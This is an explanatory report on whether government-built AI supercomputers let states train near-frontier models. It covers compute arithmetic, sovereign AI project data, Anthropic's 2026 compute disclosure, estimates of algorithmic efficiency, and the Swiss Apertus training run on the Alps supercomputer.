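# Do National AI Supercomputers Spread Frontier-Scale Training to Many States?

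## What training a frontier model takes, and what governments are building

A national AI supercomputer is a large group of AI chips that a government buys, subsidises or hosts for use within its own country. Since 2023 governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have ordered such machines, ranging from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands. Companies in the United States and China have developed almost all of the leading AI models, and many of the buyers want to depend less on those two countries. How much a machine reduces that dependence depends on its use. A state whose machine can train a model close to the best in the world joins a very small group, which will stay about as small if the new machines mostly run models that others made or support university research.

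The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. How much a given number of them can do depends on the task, and training a model is very different from running one.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model and usually the largest. Developers pass trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm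 strengthens whatever led to high scores. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

Pretraining is hard to host because it is a single job. In the usual arrangement, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Before starting the next batch, all the groups have to combine the adjustments they have computed so that the copies stay identical. A large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers split each copy over many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results many times per batch. Because of these exchanges, one slow link delays the whole job. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts fibre-optic cables and specialised high-speed networks among the basic equipment of an AI data center. Accelerators with a network fast enough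 for this work form a tightly coupled cluster. A country with ten clusters of 1,000 accelerators in ten cities does not have the equivalent of one cluster of 10,000, at least with standard methods. Low-communication training aims to let distant sites train a model together while exchanging updates only occasionally.

Inference has no such constraint, because each user's request is independent of the others. An operator can put copies of a model in many small clusters and send each request to whichever has room. A big model may still need several accelerators with plenty of memory and fast links among them, but these fit in a server or a few racks. The research group Epoch AI now rates chips for inference by memory and communication as well as by operations per second. On that measure, according to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing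 capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operations per second are therefore a better guide to how fast a national cluster can train a model than to how many users it can serve.

Post-training falls between pretraining and inference in how much it depends on fast links. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which is inference, and loosely connected machines can share that work, but updating the parameters still requires fast links. A developer can also skip pretraining and start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

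All these jobs compete for the same chips. Stanford HAI notes that once a model has many users, answering them can use more energy within months than training the model did. A government that wants its ministries, hospitals and companies to use AI can fill a large cluster without training any models.

### How long a training run takes

Researchers express training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For pretraining a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

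training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. A traditional model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a fraction of the network, so it can be very large in total and still take relatively little compute to train.

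A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP. That figure is a convenient yardstick for frontier-scale training in 2026, meaning a run about as large as those behind the leading laboratories' current models, though some of those models took less. The time such a run needs follows from a simple division:

time = training compute ÷ (number of accelerators × peak speed × utilization)

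Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other, and while the run recovers from faults. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a government has 10,000 H100s and its engineers reach 30% utilization, the cluster performs about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 390 days.

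| H100-class accelerators | Days for 10^25 FLOP | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 5,000 | 78 | 780 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 390 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 98 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 39 |

By this arithmetic, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a frontier-scale run. Better engineering could shorten the run to about 293 days by raising utilization to 40%. Using 8-bit precision doubles the H100's peak speed and could halve the training time if utilization stayed the same. But the formula covers only one successful pretraining run. Experiments, false starts and post-training would need more computing time, and the calculation assumes that nobody else uses the machine for thirteen months.

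An easier goal is to train a near-frontier model, one at most about a year behind the best public models in measured capability. The amount of compute this requires is not fixed. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a training method yields per unit of compute, keeps improving, so later developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute.

The leading companies' sites are much larger, however. Stanford HAI puts the world's stock of AI computing at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the unit converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power). The cluster of 10,000 H100s is about 0.06% of that. The same survey estimates that the largest training runs in its data, such as the one for xAI's Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts. By June 2026, a 100-megawatt data center was large but no longer of frontier-training scale, according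 to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The study estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips by December 2025. Each is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. At equal utilization, that site could finish the 390-day run in about sixteen days.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that most of the ten countries they modelled would need two to three years to get from government approval to running chips. If the trend continues, a cluster planned to match the record at approval would have about a tenth of the record capacity two years later.

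### What governments are building

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government AI projects outside the United States and China. The August 2026 version, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, counts 185 sovereign AI projects, using data to June. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. A companion article from the same month, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, gives 184 projects in 67 countries, or about one country in three. There was only one project in January 2023.

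The total includes only projects that meet the criteria in the methodology published with CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). A project must have a documented government instrument, such as a contract, a law or a memorandum of understanding, and an actual contribution of money or other resources. Its stated aim must be to protect or advance a national interest through domestic AI capacity. If its budget is public, it must include at least $2 million of government money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If no budget is public, CNAS judges the project by its hardware or the size of its model. Computing equipment must be in the country or region concerned, but a foreign company may own and operate it if a public body is a party to the deal or funds it.

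The $2 million floor, enough to buy a few dozen accelerators, is deliberately low because CNAS does not want to confuse a country's wealth with its ambition. As a result, the 185 projects vary widely in size. One is a French system with 112 AMD accelerators. Another is a $4.2 million facility at the University of Cape Town that expects about 100 users in its first year. A third, in Abu Dhabi, has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which makes it about as powerful as the 10,000 H100s in the example above and the only one of the three that could attempt a frontier-scale run.

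Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. Infrastructure's share is growing. CNAS classes 80% of the projects added in the first half of 2026 as infrastructure, up from 62% in the previous six months. Only one government in five has a project with an explicit data component. Governments are mostly buying infrastructure, which is the input that money can obtain fastest, and few are combining it with the other things a model needs.

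Spending is far more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top group, CNAS finds, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not consistently separate them. CNAS therefore warns against treating the overall total as a measure of deployed capital. A project's budget is also a poor guide to how many chips it has. The Abu Dhabi project has a budget of $3.54 billion, but 4,000 accelerators, at tens of thousands of dollars each, would cost a few hundred million at most. The rest of the budget must pay for other things or for future chips.

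More than three-fifths of the projects also disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the accelerators for 45% of the infrastructure projects, which gives the US government leverage over them because it licenses chip exports. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but CNAS finds it hard to imagine any government cluster outside China operating without American technology in the near term.

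### Who has the world's AI compute

Most writers on sovereign AI give similar figures for each country's share of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, China at 14% and the European Union at under 5%. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the United States at 75% and China at 15%, and CNAS puts the two countries' combined share at 90%. These estimates are not all independent, because CNAS and Phillips-Robins and colleagues both cite Epoch AI's mid-2025 analysis of large clusters.

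Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production figures, that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Much of the difference between this and the earlier estimate of about 10% for the rest of the world could come from the change of method, so the comparison does not show that other countries have been catching up. The earlier estimate used a sample of known clusters, which tends to miss smaller and less public installations, but customs records can capture their chips at the border.

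Each dataset has gaps. Epoch AI's survey of individual data centers, which relies on satellite images and building permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that its estimates by owner leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. A separate Epoch AI study estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all compute in China. That study also leaves out Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, which they can rent through the cloud.

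Renting points to a larger difficulty, because a chip can be in one country, its owner in another and its user in a third. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, including much that they operate abroad. Epoch AI points out in the notes to its ownership data that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on. A country's total compute also does not show how much of it a single training run could use. A country with 50,000 accelerators would have the same share of world compute whether they were in one tightly coupled cluster or spread across two hundred server rooms.

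Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up, by country, the estimated training compute of the frontier models in an Epoch AI database. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it. If other countries have around 18% of the chips, this suggests that most of those chips are used for something other than frontier training. This inference is loose, since the database includes only models that Epoch AI considers notable and whose compute it can estimate. It is also limited evidence about national ability, because most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes.

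### Two positions

Optimists hold that clusters of this kind bring near-frontier training within reach of many states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that compute is the input to AI that governments can most readily influence. Skilled people and good data take years to accumulate, while a data center is useful from the day it opens. Hosting one may then attract researchers, whose results justify further investment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in under six weeks, and better algorithms steadily improve the models that can be trained with that much compute. A state can also start from an open-weight model and skip the most expensive stage of training. The number of sovereign models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026.

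Some governments act on this view. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT funds a program to train models from scratch, to help the country become one of the top three AI powers. The Carnegie paper itself stops well short of the full claim. It says that only a handful of countries can currently provide the infrastructure for the most compute-intensive work, and that a host country does not automatically control the models trained on its soil. Its case for domestic compute rests as much on taxes, bargaining power and security of supply as on training.

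Announced plans also give the optimists some support. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. A fraction of that would be enough for frontier-scale runs, if the projects are built and the host country gets to use them. But the forecast also projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold only about 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade.

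Chavez, Chilukuri and Scanlon, who compile the CNAS index, take the sceptical view that most of these clusters will serve inference, research and the adaptation of existing models. In their view only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital for a competitive frontier model, and most governments know it. Most model projects that disclose a base are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, and Meta's Llama appears in 14 of 25. The models trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. On this account most governments want to be able to run and modify a model at home without a foreign company's permission, rather than to compete at the frontier, and a modest cluster is enough for that.

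In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that independence across every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, is infeasible for almost any country. They also warn that sovereign systems may end up as stranded or underused investments. CSET likewise describes what countries build as "partial sovereignty". Both are probably right about independence, but a country can train a model without it. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained a model with 519 billion parameters from scratch on Nvidia accelerators. A state that imports all its chips can still produce a strong model as long as it can keep importing them.

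The stronger sceptical argument concerns the size of a single training run and who gets to use the machine. The optimistic case requires that near-frontier models can be trained with much less than frontier-scale compute, and that a government will give one team most of a national cluster for months while hospitals, universities and start-ups wait. Neither the number of projects nor a country's share of the world's chips shows whether those conditions hold.

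## How much compute frontier models used in 2026: Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave some direct evidence of how much compute a leading model takes to train. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on the social network X and added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. The disclosure affects laws that use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold, treaty proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters, and estimates of what a national cluster could train.

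Anthropic published no figure for any individual model and did not explain its accounting. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training. A FLOP total does not distinguish 8-bit operations from the slower 16-bit ones, and it is unclear how Anthropic counts a model that builds on an earlier one. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from hardware and prices, guesses that Anthropic kept pretraining some models between releases, and that one version of its Opus model may have learned partly from a larger model, Mythos. If the totals leave out the compute behind Mythos, a newcomer with no such model to learn from would need more compute than Anthropic's figure suggests.

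The word "most" also means that the strongest models could have used more compute. Mythos and Fable, the top class of Claude models, are the obvious candidates. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier guessed that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found this in line with the long-run growth of training compute. Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and that earlier Opus models used less than that.

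Even on that reading, training a near-frontier model can take less than 10^26 FLOP. Any model that advanced the frontier when Anthropic released it in 2026 was less than a year old that December, so it was at most about a year behind the best public models.

At 30% utilization, a government with 10,000 H100s would need almost eleven years for a run of 10^27 FLOP and thirteen months for one of 10^26. Nesov now guesses that the Opus 4 models had about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter. By the rule of thumb, that is roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the cluster a little over nine months. If "considerably less" means something like 3 × 10^25 FLOP for other models, the run would take about four months. A determined government could reserve a national machine for that long, but its engineers would need methods as good as Anthropic's.

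### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Kaplan attributed the low totals to better methods, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an informal guess that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest.

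A developer can estimate a gain in training efficiency by comparing the compute used to train a new model with the compute the old methods would have needed to match it. Tom Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses earlier runs to plot how performance rose with compute under the 2025 methods, then extends that curve to calculate that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about threefold.

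The efficiency gain depends on the size of the run, because many improvements help large models more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If the company in the first example had tried its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might have measured a 2.5-fold gain instead of a threefold one. A state that trains at a tenth of the leaders' scale may therefore gain less from the same methods than they do.

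Outsiders cannot see a company's internal curves, so they work from published benchmark scores. These are hard to compare over time, since strong models soon get nearly everything right on an old test and weak models get nothing right on a new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

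score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues then find the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same one.

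A fixed capability scale lets researchers estimate how much less compute later methods need to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues put the reduction at about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, close to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so being a year behind means trailing by roughly that much. The scale's main simplification is using one number for every ability. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than the formula predicted and worse on one that mixed text with images.

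Progress may have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examines figures that OpenAI published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

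This does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times faster, because larger runs lower the loss just as better methods do, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. Capability also does not track the loss closely. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Efficiency estimates that cover only pretraining exclude these gains.

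### Catching up with a known capability

Sixfold a year may be too low for a state that only wants to match an existing model, because the first developer to reach a given level may use more compute than necessary, and later ones can avoid its mistakes. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* finds that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark level has fallen by a median of about sixteenfold a year and an average of nearly sixtyfold.

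A critic objected in the comments that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author left both out, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the estimates range from barely above one to more than 19,000 depending on the capability level, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Some of the apparent gain may not be real, because later models have had more chance to train on benchmark questions. Reasoning models' scores also come partly from extra compute at inference, which a state would have to pay for every time someone used the model.

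The two sides ended up fairly close. The author's best guess is twentyfold a year, with a range from 2 to 200. The critic agreed that the older threefold figure, which comes from pretraining alone, is too low for catching up.

The table shows how the compute needed for a fixed capability falls at three rates, starting from a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The brackets give the training time on 10,000 H100s at 30% utilization.

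| Annual gain | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10^26 (390 days) | 3.3 × 10^25 (130 days) | 1.1 × 10^25 (43 days) | 3.7 × 10^24 (14 days) |
| 6-fold | 10^26 (390 days) | 1.7 × 10^25 (65 days) | 2.8 × 10^24 (11 days) | 4.6 × 10^23 (2 days) |
| 16-fold | 10^26 (390 days) | 6.3 × 10^24 (24 days) | 3.9 × 10^23 (1.5 days) | 2.4 × 10^22 (2 hours) |

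If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a government that waits two years could train the equivalent of today's model in eleven days. The last figure in the table, two hours, is a reason not to extend these trends very far, since it is hard to believe that 10,000 H100s will ever train a model as good as today's best that quickly.

Waiting does not help a government stay near the frontier, because the frontier moves too. To be one year behind, a model has to match the leaders' runs of a year ago, which takes the compute those runs used divided by the annual efficiency gain. If leading runs stay at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency grows sixfold a year, a state needs 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP every year, or 65 days on the same cluster. If leading runs grow fourfold a year, so does the requirement. Unless the government keeps buying chips, training would then take 260 days a year later and almost three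 years the year after that.

The evidence on how much compute leading training runs will use is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that their compute has historically grown by a factor of four to five a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Kaplan thinks that, as research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed into 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

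### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), and each developer gets more out of the compute it already has (the performance effect). The performance effect also helps a company with a hundred times the compute of its rivals, so that company tends to reach new capabilities first. Smaller developers reach them later, when the cost has fallen. On this argument, efficiency spreads old capabilities widely without letting small developers catch up with large ones, and any dangerous new capability should appear first at a few companies, which gives others some time to prepare.

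Anthropic's figures fit the performance effect well. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on Anthropic's own capability index, and the later Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. An unreleased internal model had reached 186.3 by November. The company evidently used its better methods to build more capable models rather than to build the same model more cheaply.

The access effect is harder to test with data from a company that has so much compute. CNAS found that sovereign models trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier. If compute were the only obstacle, states with the largest national clusters should by now be training models close to the frontier of 2025. The gap could be because few governments have given one team enough machine time, or because the teams lack the methods, and the disclosure is not enough to tell which.

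Anthropic's disclosure complicates one step in the argument. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect large developers to stay ahead by putting more compute into training. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, Anthropic can lead without putting most of its compute into a single run. A good part of its advantage must then come from the research behind its methods, and that research also uses a great deal of compute.

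### Research compute beyond the final run

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had access to at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30% utilization, a million could perform a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days, or about 1% of their annual capacity. The same run would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s thirteen months.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30% utilization. At an assumed $3 an hour, it would cost about $280 million, or less than 1% of Anthropic's annual rate of spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026,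 three times as much as the year before.

Much of a lab's compute spending goes to serving customers, so the total overstates what research costs. The rest goes partly to small experiments that test ideas before a big run, to runs that fail, and to generating synthetic data with existing models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Outsiders know little about how labs divide their research compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed compute allocation as a public measure of that pace. It estimated that about 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither number separates final training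 runs from experiments. The claim that final runs are a small part of the total therefore relies on comparisons like the ones above, which are rough but leave a wide margin for error.

A state with little research compute can still hire good researchers, but they would improve their methods slowly. As Karthik Tadepalli explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), researchers supply ideas, and experiments show which ones work. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. By that formula, a national team with the same labor as a leading lab and a hundredth of its research compute would progress about one-eighth as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, and the comparison assumes that the team has to discover everything for itself. A team that only wants to follow the leaders can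 copy whatever they publish.

Leading labs keep much of their best work secret. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

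A team that uses old methods can lose the whole benefit of training later. Suppose again that efficiency grows sixfold a year, and that a team wants to match a year-old model that took 10^26 FLOP. With the latest methods, it needs a sixth of the original compute, or 65 days on 10,000 H100s. With six-month-old methods, it needs about 40%, or 159 days. With year-old methods, it needs all of the original compute, or 390 days.

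*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warns that other developers could speed up by obtaining leaked or stolen methods. A government can hardly base a budget on getting such leaks, and a description of a method is not always enough to reproduce it. For example, Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practice, and a national team would have to build or buy its own.

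## Switzerland: training Apertus from scratch on a public supercomputer

In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model trained from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer. They published the model's parameters, training data and code, and later described the faults they had encountered. Together, these provide an unusually full record of what a national supercomputer can do when one team has a large part of it for months.

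### How CSCS adapted Alps

Alps has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, four to a server. Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator whose peak speed matches an H100's, so Alps is about as large as the 10,000-H100 cluster in the earlier calculations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the servers and the Slingshot-11 network, which connects each accelerator at 200 gigabits a second. Climate researchers, weather forecasters and other scientists also use Alps, mostly for simulations, which need different software from a training run.

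*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how CSCS deals with this by using software to divide the machine into virtual clusters. Each has its own system settings and tools, but all share one network. Engineers can move a server between clusters by changing its label and reconfiguring it. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) puts the machine-learning cluster at about 1,500 servers during the Apertus runs, or 6,000 accelerators, more than half of the machine's total.

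The arrangement let CSCS change drivers for the Apertus team without disrupting the weather forecasters. CSCS could also lend the team extra servers as the release date approached and keep training going at a minimum pace when other priority jobs took most of the machine.

### How much compute the run took

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. Both models use all their parameters for every token, so the rule of thumb for the larger one gives

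6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A more detailed count by Hernández-Cano and colleagues comes to 6.74 × 10^24. The run was therefore about one-sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP yardstick.

The hardware records are consistent with this. The run used 2,048 to 4,096 accelerators at a time for roughly three months, or over 6 million accelerator-hours in total. At peak speed, 6 million hours would have yielded about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilization was roughly 30%. The team's best measured speed, 723 tokens a second per accelerator, implies nearly the same utilization. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the price assumed earlier for an H100, the run would have cost about $18 million.

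The 6 million hours leave out time lost to loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with a working setup, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 accelerators, including overheads. Training alone would take 59 days at 723 tokens a second per accelerator. Averaged over the full 90 days, utilization falls to about 20%. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take about nineteen months instead of thirteen.

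### Keeping 4,096 accelerators in step

Training one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes at least 32 accelerators, or eight servers, so a run on 4,096 accelerators can hold up to 128 copies working in step. The learning process was stable, with only one numerical failure, which the team blames on hardware. But early runs with identical settings progressed at very different speeds and often stopped.

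Storage caused much of the variation. The prepared text filled about 63 terabytes on a file system that all of Alps shared, and whenever other users' jobs put a load on it, the accelerators had to wait for data. Engineers moved the text to solid-state drives, which handle many small reads well, and sent the large backup files to ordinary disks. They also spread the biggest files over several storage servers, because thousands of processes opened the same 20-gigabyte software package at the start of each job. Some of the trouble came back with the 8-billion-parameter model, which got through text faster than the larger model and so put more load on storage, even though it ran on fewer servers.

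The network slowed down as the runs grew. CSCS and its industry partners traced this to libfabric, the software library that passes messages over Slingshot. Under heavy traffic, small control messages waited behind bulk data because the library sent them in the wrong traffic class. The correction is now part of libfabric, so other owners of Slingshot machines get it too. The team also merged many small exchanges between accelerators into fewer large ones, since every exchange has a fixed delay regardless of size.

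Several faults were in the drivers and the operating system. On a GH200, the processor and the accelerator share their memory, and an Nvidia feature for moving data between them flooded some processor cores with interruptions. CSCS switched the feature off until Nvidia had a fix. The operating system also left copies of files in the accelerators' memory, so training jobs ran out of space. As a stopgap, engineers cleared these copies before each job and used a server only if at least 90% of its accelerator memory was available. Another bug crashed whole servers. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest Linux version CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it, so the engineers built a workaround into Nvidia's driver.

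Size makes rare faults common. During later work on reinforcement learning, Coles and colleagues found that two programs on the same server sometimes picked the same network port, which stopped the job. The chance was about 0.6% at small scale. If that is the chance for each server, the chance of at least one clash among 256 servers is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 ≈ 79%

which is very close to the 78% they report. A fault in an Nvidia compiler library followed the same pattern during pretraining. It was hard to reproduce in small tests, yet it made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup until the team replaced the library.

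Since something failed every few hours, the team also had to limit the time lost to each restart. The software saved the model's full state every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at top speed, while training continued. Each job queued the next one, and CSCS kept spare servers ready to replace broken ones.

Before the fixes, throughput on 2,048 accelerators fluctuated sharply and was repeatedly interrupted. With all of them in place, it was almost constant, with small regular dips. On 4,096 accelerators the system kept about 80% of the efficiency it had on 32, so 128 times as many chips did about 102 times as much work.

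The team tried to speed up training by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. This raised throughput by about 26%, but after some 300 billion tokens the model's error rose sharply, and the team went back to 16-bit. Governments that plan around the higher 8-bit speed of their chips may not achieve that speed in training.

These repairs made a scientific supercomputer work as a tightly coupled training system. The chips and network were good enough from the start, and most of the effort went into the software between them and the model. That work needed CSCS's own specialists and direct help from HPE and Nvidia, and the core of the project lasted about eight months. A government that buys a similar machine would benefit from some of the fixes but would still need people who can find new faults.

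### Effects on other users

The Apertus team also caused problems for the scientists who shared Alps with it. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 server-hours, but it loaded the storage so heavily that the file system became less available to everyone else. When the team contacted huge numbers of websites to check whether they allowed AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Blocking CSCS's addresses would have cut off unrelated projects. During work on the next version, a mass download of images got one of the shared addresses blacklisted, and the team stopped downloading until it had built a better filter.

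A storm delayed Apertus by interrupting Alps's cooling system, which uses lake water. The project also lost some time on the machine to groups competing for the Gordon Bell prize, a supercomputing award. Coles and colleagues advise planners to allow for such interruptions from the start.

### Apertus 1.5

For the second version of Apertus, released in October 2026, the team continued pretraining the existing models instead of starting again. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. The new data included images and sound, which the team converted into tokens so that the models could process them much like text. The larger model's additional training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, some 13% of the compute used in its original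 run.

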